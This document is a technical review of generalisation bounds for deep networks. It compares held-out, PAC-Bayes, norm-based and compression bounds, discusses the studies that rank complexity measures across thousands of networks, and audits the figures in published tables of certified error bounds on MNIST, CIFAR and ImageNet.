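The tightest bounds for neural networks are held-out bounds or closely related ones, and these explain the least about why a network generalises. A convolutional network, a nearest-neighbour rule and a person labelling by hand all get the same held-out bound if they make the same number of errors on the same number of images. The calculation uses no information about how the classifier works, so it cannot explain why the error rate is low.

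Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, describe the held-out bound as "essentially silent" when treated as a theory. Its value depends on every detail of the trained weights and the data, and implies nothing about what would happen if any of them changed. VC theory, at the opposite extreme, ignores nearly all the details, and its predictions about wider and deeper networks are wrong. Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a satisfactory theory has to lie in between, giving up some precision to depend on fewer details.

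Wide-margin support vector machines illustrate the difficulty of treating a tight bound as an explanation. If there are far more examples than input dimensions, VC theory explains why the classifier generalises, and the margin is irrelevant. If accuracy stays the same as the number of dimensions grows past the number of examples, VC theory fails, but a bound based on the margin can still work. A third bound, based on the length of the learned weight vector, may match the risk closely. But halving the weights after training would halve the bound's value without changing any predictions, so the length predicts the risk in this setting without causing it.

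### Two lists of requirements

Nagarajan and Kolter name four properties that theorists want from an explanatory bound in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, and add a fifth about sample size. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) propose an overlapping list of seven in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*.

| Requirement | Nagarajan and Kolter | Valle-Pérez and Louis |
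|---|---|---|
| Is small, or at least non-vacuous | yes | yes |
| Changes with width and depth as the error does | yes | yes, for all differences between architectures |
| Applies to the network SGD produced, unmodified | yes | |
| Rises with the share of wrong training labels | yes | yes, and with the difficulty of the dataset |
| Falls with sample size as the error does | yes (the fifth) | yes |
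| Reflects differences between training algorithms | | yes |
| Is cheap to compute | | yes |
| Rests on a theorem whose assumptions hold in use | | yes |

In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no bound that met even the first four of their requirements. Valle-Pérez and Louis add that the right compromise depends on the purpose. For example, someone choosing an architecture may care little about a rigorous proof.

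The held-out bound meets, or very nearly meets, every requirement in the table. It is calculated from the test error, so it changes whenever that error does, whatever the cause. The requirements therefore can't distinguish an explanation from a measurement unless they also restrict what the bound can be calculated from. Valle-Pérez and Louis consider only predictions made from the training set, and Jiang and colleagues exclude validation data from their complexity measures.

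### A bound from the probability of fitting the data

Valle-Pérez and Louis also derived a PAC-Bayes bound whose prior is a distribution over functions instead of weights. A draw from this prior is the function that the network computes when its weights are chosen at random, as at initialisation. The marginal likelihood, $P(S)$, is the probability that such a random network labels all $n$ training examples correctly.

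The theorem covers problems with two classes. Draw $h$ from the prior restricted to functions with no training errors. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, the following holds with probability at least $1-\gamma$ over the draw of $h$:

$$-\ln\left(1-R(h)\right)<\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln n+\ln\frac1\delta+\ln\frac1\gamma}{n-1}.$$

If the prior gave all $2^n$ labellings of the training inputs equal probability, $\ln(1/P(S))$ would be $n\ln2$ and the bound would be just above 50%, which is chance level. With 10,000 examples and $\delta=\gamma=0.05$, a bound of 10% requires $P(S)$ to be about $10^{-451}$, far larger than the probability of about $10^{-3010}$ that coin tosses would produce the right labels.

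Many weight settings compute the same function, and a prior over functions does not distinguish between them. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that the KL divergence between two distributions over weights is never smaller than the divergence between the resulting distributions over functions. This is one reason to expect a prior over functions to give a smaller bound than the usual Gaussian distributions over weights.

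A probability like $10^{-451}$ is too small to estimate by sampling networks. Valle-Pérez and Louis instead used the fact that an infinitely wide network with random weights behaves as a Gaussian process, so its outputs for any set of images have a joint normal distribution. They estimated the covariances from random initialisations and then approximated the probability that every output has the right sign. Neither step has guaranteed accuracy, so the resulting values are not certified.

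They tested the bound in more than 1,000 experiments, with 19 architectures and five image datasets whose classes they had merged into two. All the networks reached zero training error. The bound was non-vacuous and rose with the share of wrong labels. Given enough training data, it usually ranked the datasets correctly by difficulty. On 1,000 images of handwritten Japanese characters, it correctly ranked three versions of a convolutional network that differed in their pooling. Across architectures in general, the bound clearly correlated with test error, but the differences in error were small.

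The bound also followed the learning curve, the fall in test error as the training set grows. There is a simple reason for this. By the chain rule of probability,

$$\ln\frac1{P(S)}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{1}{P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{examples }1\text{ to }i-1)}.$$

Each term measures how well a predictor trained on the earlier examples predicts the next one. If the predictor is only slightly uncertain each time, the term is close to the predictor's probability of error, and the bound is roughly the error averaged over the course of learning. When the error falls like $n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, this average is $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the final error, or twice it for $\alpha=1/2$. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove a version of this result and conclude that, for large samples, the bound is within a constant factor of the best possible.

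The training set also serves as a long series of held-out tests, which partly explains the bound's success. But the predictor in these tests comes from the architecture's random initialisation, so the bound can be computed without training a network. It helps explain generalisation in a way that a held-out bound does not, because a low value means that the architecture already favoured functions like the correct one before training.

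They judge that the bound meets the requirements on data difficulty, sample size, architecture and numerical size. The computation required grows with the cube of the sample size, which makes more than about 100,000 examples impractical. The theorem is rigorous for networks drawn exactly from the restricted prior. Applying it to SGD relies on experiments in which SGD found functions with roughly the same probabilities as that distribution gives them. The bound fails the requirement on training algorithms because it has the same value for all of them. The Gaussian process approximation also cannot reflect a network's width.

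### Ranking thousands of networks

Another way to test an explanation is to train many networks and check whether a proposed complexity measure is larger for those that generalise worse. Jiang and colleagues did this by varying seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the training algorithm. Three choices for each gave $3^7=2{,}187$ convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and repeats and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training every network at the same cross-entropy loss, because otherwise the training loss alone would have helped to predict how the networks ranked on generalisation.

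Their first score was Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of networks that a measure ranks in the same order as the generalisation gap, minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. This score can mislead when one setting affects the gap much more than the others do. A measure that reflected only depth, and was otherwise random, would have a $\tau$ of 0.36. They therefore also calculated $\tau$ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, averaged the results for each setting, and then averaged across the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this second score, $\Psi$.

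| Measure | $\tau$ | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The spectral-norm bound, similar to that of Bartlett and colleagues, ranked the networks backwards for each of the seven settings. This may be partly because more dropout usually reduced the generalisation gap but increased the norms. With its sign reversed, the bound would have predicted generalisation better than both the path norm and the PAC-Bayes bound. But that would be evidence against the theory behind the bound, in which larger norms mean a weaker guarantee.

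The best measure in the table is based on how far one can change the weights, in proportion to their size, before the worst-case training error exceeds 10%. Networks that tolerated larger changes generalised better. This quantity is only one part of a bound. Jiang and colleagues derived complete bounds from the same idea, but these did not improve on the original versions. Valle-Pérez and Louis point out that no theorem accounts for the correlation.

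Even a high $\Psi$ doesn't establish that the measure affects the gap. A smaller batch size, for instance, could reduce both without the measure affecting the gap at all. Jiang and colleagues tried to rule out such cases with a further conditional independence test, but they call $\Psi$ only a small step towards establishing causes. They also used fairly small networks and trained them all without data augmentation.

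### The worst case instead of the average

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because a measure that predicts the effect of batch size well but the effect of depth badly can still have a good average score. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as a depth of three against a depth of four, with ten training runs for each setting. For each pair, they calculated how often a measure wrongly predicted which run would have the larger generalisation gap, leaving out differences small enough to be noise. They then scored each measure by its highest error rate on any pair.

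They evaluated 24 measures this way, using 1.6 million pairs of runs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Every measure had at least one pair of settings on which all its predictions were wrong, whereas random guessing would have been wrong half the time.

The score is strict, because a measure that is right almost everywhere can fail on one bad pair of settings. The results for individual settings are more informative. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would reduce the generalisation gap, but some norm-based bounds grew with sample size for shallow, narrow networks. Norm-based measures did best on changes in learning rate. No measure was reliable for depth. One PAC-Bayes measure of flatness did well when depth rose from three to four but failed completely from four to five, with nearly all its failures on CIFAR-10. Changes in width affected the gap so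 little that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons could be distinguished from noise.

The two studies disagree in places. Jiang and colleagues found that the path norm had a $\tau$ of 0.93 for depth, whereas Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that did much better than a coin toss for depth on CIFAR-10, even on average. Most of the networks in Jiang's study used dropout, and none in Dziugaite's did. A measure's success in one population of networks is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed in another.

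### Changing the measure without changing the network

Zhang and Louis, whose path-norm experiments showed how strongly a measure can depend on the learning rate, also give an example in which the test error cannot change. They consider scale-invariant networks, in which multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every output unchanged. Many modern networks are effectively scale-invariant because they have normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network.

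Zhang and Louis compare two ways of training such a network by SGD with momentum. The first uses a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay, while the second uses an exponentially growing learning rate and suitably adjusted weight decay. They prove that both produce exactly the same function at every step. The only difference is that after $t$ steps the second network's weights are larger by a factor of $\alpha^{-t}$, for a constant $\alpha$ below 1. With a momentum of 0.9, an initial learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, this factor grows by 0.05% per step, so after 20,000 steps the second network's weights are about 22,000 times as large as the first's.

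Any measure proportional to the size of the weights grows by the same factor, and a product over several layers grows far more. Dividing by the margin does not correct for this, because the outputs, and therefore the margins, stay the same.

Less artificial changes have similar effects. Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST past the point where it fitted every training image. With SGD and momentum, the path norm was around 500 and slowly fell. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, it rose from about 0.01 to 1 and was still rising after the training accuracy had reached 100%. The test errors with the two optimisers remained comparable.

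A good measure should arguably depend on the training algorithm, since different algorithms can find networks that generalise differently. Zhang and Louis accept this where the predictions change, but they object to measures that change by orders of magnitude when the predictions and the test error hardly do. This is a fair minimum standard, but stability alone is weak evidence that a measure is good. The number of weights was among the most stable measures on their instability score, yet it ranked the networks backwards in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues.

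### Breaking the structure in the data

Lotfi and colleagues tested their compression bounds by changing the data or the network in ways known to affect generalisation. They first compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with 500,000 weights. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network was more compressible and had the lower bound, in line with its better accuracy in practice.

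They then shuffled the pixels of the images. Convolutional layers rely on neighbouring pixels being related, so the convolutional network became much harder to compress, and its bound rose above that of the fully connected network. The fully connected network was unaffected because it ignores which pixels are neighbours. Shuffling the labels raised every bound to 100%, because the networks could not fit the labels in a small subspace, and in a large one their descriptions were longer than the training data.

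The third test concerned symmetry. A rotation-equivariant network processes a rotated image in the same way as the original, apart from the rotation itself. On randomly rotated MNIST digits, these networks were more compressible than ordinary ones and had smaller generalisation bounds.

Pretraining on other data also tightened the bounds. Starting from a network trained on SVHN lowered the MNIST bound from 11.6% to 9.0%, and starting from CIFAR-10 lowered the Fashion-MNIST bound from 32.8% to 28.2%. Lotfi and colleagues interpret this as compression too, because the change from the pretrained network to the new one has a short description if the two tasks are related.

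Lotfi and colleagues also compared SGD with full-batch training, which uses all the training images at every step and so has no random noise from small batches. Some researchers believe that SGD finds networks that generalise because of this noise. The error bounds were nearly equal, at 11.6% for SGD and 11.2% for full-batch training on MNIST, and 74.7% and 75.3% on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the noise is not necessary for understanding generalisation. The MNIST result supports this better than the CIFAR-10 result, because two networks with bounds of about 75% could have very different true error rates.

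### Is compressibility the explanation?

The case for compressibility starts from the theorem, which guarantees a small generalisation gap for any network with a short enough description, regardless of how it was found. In the experiments, shuffling the data removes the structure that makes learning possible, and the descriptions get longer. No norm-based bound is both non-vacuous and similarly consistent with experiments.

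Zhang and Louis doubt that these bounds are tight for the right reason. They found that the compressed network's training error was large and followed its test error closely, so most of the bound came from errors that compression had introduced. They also found that the description length barely changed as the sample grew and was similar for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The first point is serious because the compressed CIFAR-10 network is far less accurate than an ordinary ResNet, so its short description can't explain the ResNet's low test error. The second point is weaker because Zhang and Louis appear to have fixed the subspace dimension in each experiment, which nearly fixes the description length in advance. Lotfi and colleagues instead adjust the dimension to each dataset.

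A deeper objection is that the theorem starts from a compressible network and does not explain why training finds one. Lotfi and colleagues confined training to a small random subspace, so any network it found would be compressible. Surprisingly, networks confined in this way can still learn much of CIFAR-10. Ordinary training has no such restriction, and the networks it produces may be compressible for some other reason, or may generalise for a reason unrelated to compression. Lotfi and colleagues do not claim that a network must be compressible to generalise.

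The compression account can be right without explaining why training produces compressible networks. The theorem explains only why a compressible network generalises. Random-label experiments help narrow down why training produces one. The same architecture and training algorithm yield compressible networks with real labels and incompressible ones with random labels, so the algorithm alone cannot explain the difference.

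Valle-Pérez and Louis offer a partial answer. Random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. If training finds functions roughly in proportion to these probabilities, it will usually find a simple function that fits the data, provided one exists. Real images and labels evidently have enough structure for a simple function to fit them. But the calculations use infinitely wide networks, and Zhang and Louis note that these cannot capture feature learning, the way finite networks adapt their internal representations to the task.

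No experiment has directly tested whether compressibility causes generalisation, either. Shuffling pixels or labels changes the learning problem, so it can't isolate the effect of description length. Göring and colleagues came closer to a direct test of another possible cause, the grouping of classes in a network's representation, by disrupting that grouping without changing the data. A comparable experiment for compression would make networks harder to describe while keeping the data and training error the same, and measure whether test error rose.

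## How should published bounds be compared?

Published error bounds on CIFAR-10 include 58.2% and 12.4%, but these are for different kinds of network and use the labelled images in different ways, so the 46-point difference is weak evidence of which method is better. The table gives the main image results, each taken from the paper that first reported it. An "ordinary" network has fixed weights that were not changed to obtain the bound. Slack is in percentage points and is calculated from unrounded figures where the paper gives them. A dash means that the paper does not tabulate the certified network's test error.

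| Dataset | Source | Bound | Test error | Slack | Chance level | Certified predictor | Prior or held-out data | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two classes | Dziugaite and Roy | 16.1% | 3.4% | 12.7 | 50% | stochastic | random initialisation | 96.5% |
| MNIST | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 21.65% | 5.13% | 16.5 | 90% | stochastic | random initialisation | 96.5% |
| MNIST | Lotfi and colleagues | 11.6% | – | – | 90% | compressed | random initialisation | 95% |
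| MNIST | Göring and colleagues | 2.6% | 0.6% | 2.0 | 90% | ordinary | labelled folds, 10,000 unlabelled images | 95% |
| MNIST | Bazinet and colleagues | 1.79% | 0.50% | 1.3 | 90% | ordinary | labels unseen by surrogate, 10,800 unlabelled images | 99% |
| MNIST | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 1.55% | 1.04% | 0.5 | 90% | stochastic | prior trained on 50% | 96.5% |
| MNIST | Lotfi and colleagues | 1.4% | – | – | 90% | network trained on 50% | prior trained on 50% | 95% |
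| CIFAR-10 | Lotfi and colleagues | 58.2% | – | – | 90% | compressed | random initialisation | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bazinet and colleagues | 17.36% | 5.84% | 11.5 | 90% | ordinary | labels unseen by surrogate, 9,000 unlabelled images | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 16.67% | 14.75% | 1.9 | 90% | stochastic | prior trained on 70% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lotfi and colleagues | 16.6% | – | – | 90% | network trained on 80% | prior trained on 80% | 95% |
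| CIFAR-10 | Göring and colleagues | 12.4% | 4.3% | 8.0 | 90% | ordinary | labelled folds, 10,000 unlabelled images | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Lotfi and colleagues | 94.6% | – | – | 99% | compressed | random initialisation | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Göring and colleagues | 44.6% | 19.4% | 25.2 | 99% | ordinary | labelled folds, 10,000 unlabelled images | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Lotfi and colleagues | 44.4% | – | – | 99% | network trained on 80% | prior trained on 80% | 95% |
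| ImageNet | Zhou and colleagues | 96.5% | about 40% | about 56 | 99.9% | compressed, stochastic | data-independent code | 95% |
| ImageNet | Lotfi and colleagues | 93.5% | – | – | 99.9% | compressed | random initialisation | 95% |
| ImageNet | Lotfi and colleagues | 40.9% | – | – | 99.9% | network trained on 50% | prior trained on 50% | 95% |
| ImageNet | Göring and colleagues | 23.1% | 20.9% | 2.2 | 99.9% | nearest neighbours on pretrained features | 10,000 held-out labelled images | 95% |

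Published bounds differ most according to whether some labelled examples were held out of at least one stage of training. The lowest bounds with held-out examples are 1.4% on ten-class MNIST, 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 11.6%, 58.2% and 94.6% without them. The difference between a bound from one group and a bound from the other therefore mostly reflects the value of the held-out labels.

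The lowest bound and the smallest slack can also belong to different networks. On CIFAR-10, the stochastic network of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues has the smallest known slack in the table. But someone who needs an accurate classifier would prefer the ResNet-50 of Göring and colleagues, because its bound is lower and its test error is much lower.

The table leaves out Than and Phan's ImageNet figures, some of which are near 30%, because their theorem is false for networks that depend on the training sample. Göring and colleagues nevertheless describe these figures as non-vacuous certificates.

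### Errors in comparison tables

Göring and colleagues compare their bounds with earlier ones in a table whose figures, they write, come from the original publications. Several don't match.

Under MNIST, they list a network by Dziugaite and Roy with 600 hidden units, 60,000 training images, a test error of about 2.5% and a bound of about 17%. Dziugaite and Roy's original experiment used two classes and 55,000 training images, and the stochastic network with 600 units had a test error of 3.4% and a bound of 16.1%. The bound of about 17% is for a different network, with two layers of 300 units. No network in the original table has a test error near 2.5%, since the ordinary ones range from 1.3% to 1.8% and the stochastic ones from 3.2% to 3.5%.

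The number of classes matters most when comparing bounds, because it determines the error rate of random guessing. A bound of 16.1% is 34 percentage points below chance on a two-class task, but would be 74 points below chance on a ten-class task. Lotfi and colleagues avoid mixing the two by reporting two-class MNIST in a separate column.

The same table lists a bound of about 2.3% and a test error of about 1.4% for a fully connected network from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, whereas Lotfi and colleagues list a bound of 1.5% for the same paper. The paper itself reports 2.79% for the fully connected network and 1.55% for the convolutional one, so the 1.5% is correct apart from rounding, but none of its MNIST bounds is 2.3%. The 2.3% may come from an earlier preprint by members of the same group, for which Lotfi and colleagues list a bound of 2.2% on two-class MNIST.

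This error affects the claim by Göring and colleagues that their 2.6% bound on MNIST is comparable to the tightest known certificate, since 1.55% is about one percentage point lower. Their 4.9% bound for a fully connected network is also much higher than the 2.79% in the original.

The omissions matter more than the wrong digits. For Lotfi and colleagues, the table lists only the bounds without trained priors (11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on CIFAR-100). It omits their bounds with trained priors (1.4%, 16.6% and 44.4%) and the 16.67% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10. The omitted bounds are the fairer comparison, because the method of Göring and colleagues also tests a network on labelled images that it did not see in training. Their CIFAR-10 bound of 12.4% is still the lowest, but by 4 percentage points instead of 46.

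On CIFAR-100, the 44.6% bound is effectively tied with the earlier 44.4%, although Göring and colleagues write that they know of no earlier non-vacuous certificates on that dataset. Even the 94.6% in their own table is non-vacuous and below the 99% error of random guessing. Their claim is more defensible in the narrower form they use elsewhere, which covers only unmodified networks trained from scratch. But the network behind the 44.4% is arguably unmodified too, since the best bound came from leaving it unchanged after training on 80% of the data.

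Two further entries misjudge the slack or the conditions:

- The MNIST row for Lotfi and colleagues pairs the 11.6% bound with a test error of about 1%, which is typical of an ordinary LeNet-5. The bound covers the compressed network, whose training error alone must be about 4%. The slack is therefore probably no more than 8 points, not the 10.6 in the table.
- The CIFAR-10 row for Bazinet and colleagues gives 50,000 training images. The certified ResNet-18 trained on only 36,000 of them. Göring and colleagues trained theirs on all 50,000 and reported 95% confidence instead of 99%. The comparison of 13.0% with 17.36% for the same architecture is therefore not entirely between methods.

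Recomputed baselines can also vary. Lotfi and colleagues ran the method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues on Fashion-MNIST without a trained prior and reported the result as 49.1% in one table and 46.5% in another.

### What a reported bound should come with

A comparison should start with the loss each bound applies to, because bounds on different losses can have similar-looking values. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues give two bounds for each network, one on the error rate and one on cross-entropy rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For one 15-layer CIFAR-10 network, these are 0.181 and 0.076. Reading the second as a bound on the error rate would understate the actual bound by more than half.

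A report should also identify the certified predictor and give its accuracy alongside that of an ordinary network. For an MNIST network with a bound of 21.65%, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues give test errors for three ways of predicting from the same posterior. Drawing fresh weights for each image gives 5.13%, using the mean weights gives 2.57%, and a vote among 100 draws gives 2.61%. The bound covers only the first, so its slack should be measured from 5.13%. An ordinary network of the same design had a test error of 0.92%, so the certified predictor was 4.21 percentage points less accurate.

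Comparisons should account for all the data behind each bound, including which examples shaped the prior, how many remained for the bound, and which extra images the method used, with or without labels. For pretrained networks, this includes the pretraining data. The ImageNet bound of 23.1% requires the pretrained features to be independent of the 50,000 validation images used as reference and evaluation sets, and this needs to be checked when a model was trained on a very large collection of images.

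For stochastic networks, the bound also depends on how many random draws of the weights were used to estimate the training error. Suppose the average error over the draws is 1.27%. With 150,000 draws, the number used by Dziugaite and Roy and also by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the true average is at most about 1.4% at 99% confidence. With only 100 draws, the limit would be about 8.7%, and most of that would come from having too few draws, which more computing time would fix.

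Sampling error also limits how precisely bounds can be ranked. An error rate near 15%, measured on a bound set of 10,000 images, has a standard error of about 0.36 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 bounds of 16.6% and 16.67% differ by much less than that, so they are indistinguishable, though Lotfi and colleagues present theirs as an improvement.

Readers also need the held-out bound on the same data. Göring and colleagues used 10,000 test images without their labels. With the labels, the exact 95% held-out bound would be about 0.7% for their MNIST network instead of 2.6%, and about 20.1% for their CIFAR-100 network instead of 44.6%. Dziugaite and Roy set a good example in 2017 by giving an approximate held-out bound next to their own.

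### Paying for the search

Researchers usually try many settings and report the best result. If they choose it using the same data they use to compute the bound, the bound has to account for the number of settings they tried.

The compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues treat the random seed that generates the initial weights as known, so it adds nothing to the description length. This is legitimate for a seed fixed in advance. Suppose instead that someone labels 20 images by tossing a coin, so every classifier has a true error rate of 50%, and then searches $2^{22}$ seeds (about 4.2 million) for one whose untrained network gets all 20 labels right. If the networks' answers are as varied as coin tosses, each network succeeds with probability $2^{-20}$, and the search has about a 98% chance of finding at least one that does.

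The network has had no training, so its description beyond the seed has length zero. A bound that takes the seed as given is then just the held-out bound for no errors in 20, which at 95% confidence is

$$1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 13.9\%.$$

This is far below the true error rate of 50%. The search has fitted the labels by trial and error, and the seed records the result. Identifying one of $2^{22}$ seeds takes 22 bits, which is more than the 20 bits needed to write down the labels. With those bits included, the bound becomes

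$$1-\left(0.05\times2^{-22}\right)^{1/20}\approx 60\%,$$

which is valid and correctly gives no reason to prefer the network to guessing.

Choosing among $M$ settings listed in advance generally adds $\ln M$ nats to the complexity term. Lotfi and colleagues include this amount in the length of the network's description.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did not correct their certificates for the hyperparameter search. Their full grid for networks with trained priors has 1,260 combinations: seven prior scales, five dropout rates, and six pairs of learning rate and momentum each for the prior and the posterior. For a given prior, a PAC-Bayes bound covers every posterior at once, so the correction only has to count the 210 combinations that change the prior. It adds 5.3 nats, too little to change the certificates much.

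They argue that even 42 million combinations would not significantly affect the certificates. On MNIST, that many would add about 0.2 points to a bound whose slack is only 0.5 points, so the claim is slightly overstated.

Göring and colleagues' ImageNet bound of 23.1% is the lowest of eight, each for a different pretrained model tested on the same images. They correct for choosing the number of neighbours but not for choosing the model. Correcting for both would raise the bound to about 23.3%.

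Readers who pick the lowest bound from a table are also searching over bounds. Bazinet and colleagues report CIFAR-10 bounds from five kinds of surrogate, each at 99% confidence. By the union bound, all five hold together with probability at least 95%, so in any one run the lowest is valid at 95% confidence, but not at 99%. Their published values are averages over five runs. This avoids the bias of reporting only the best run, but an average is not a certificate for any one network.

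### New data from the same source

Every figure in the table applies only to new images from the same distribution as the images used for the bound. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reports that existing networks lost at least 3 points of accuracy on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set. The CIFAR-10 certificate of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues is 1.9 points above their network's test error, so a 3-point drop in accuracy would push the error above the certificate without contradicting the theorem.
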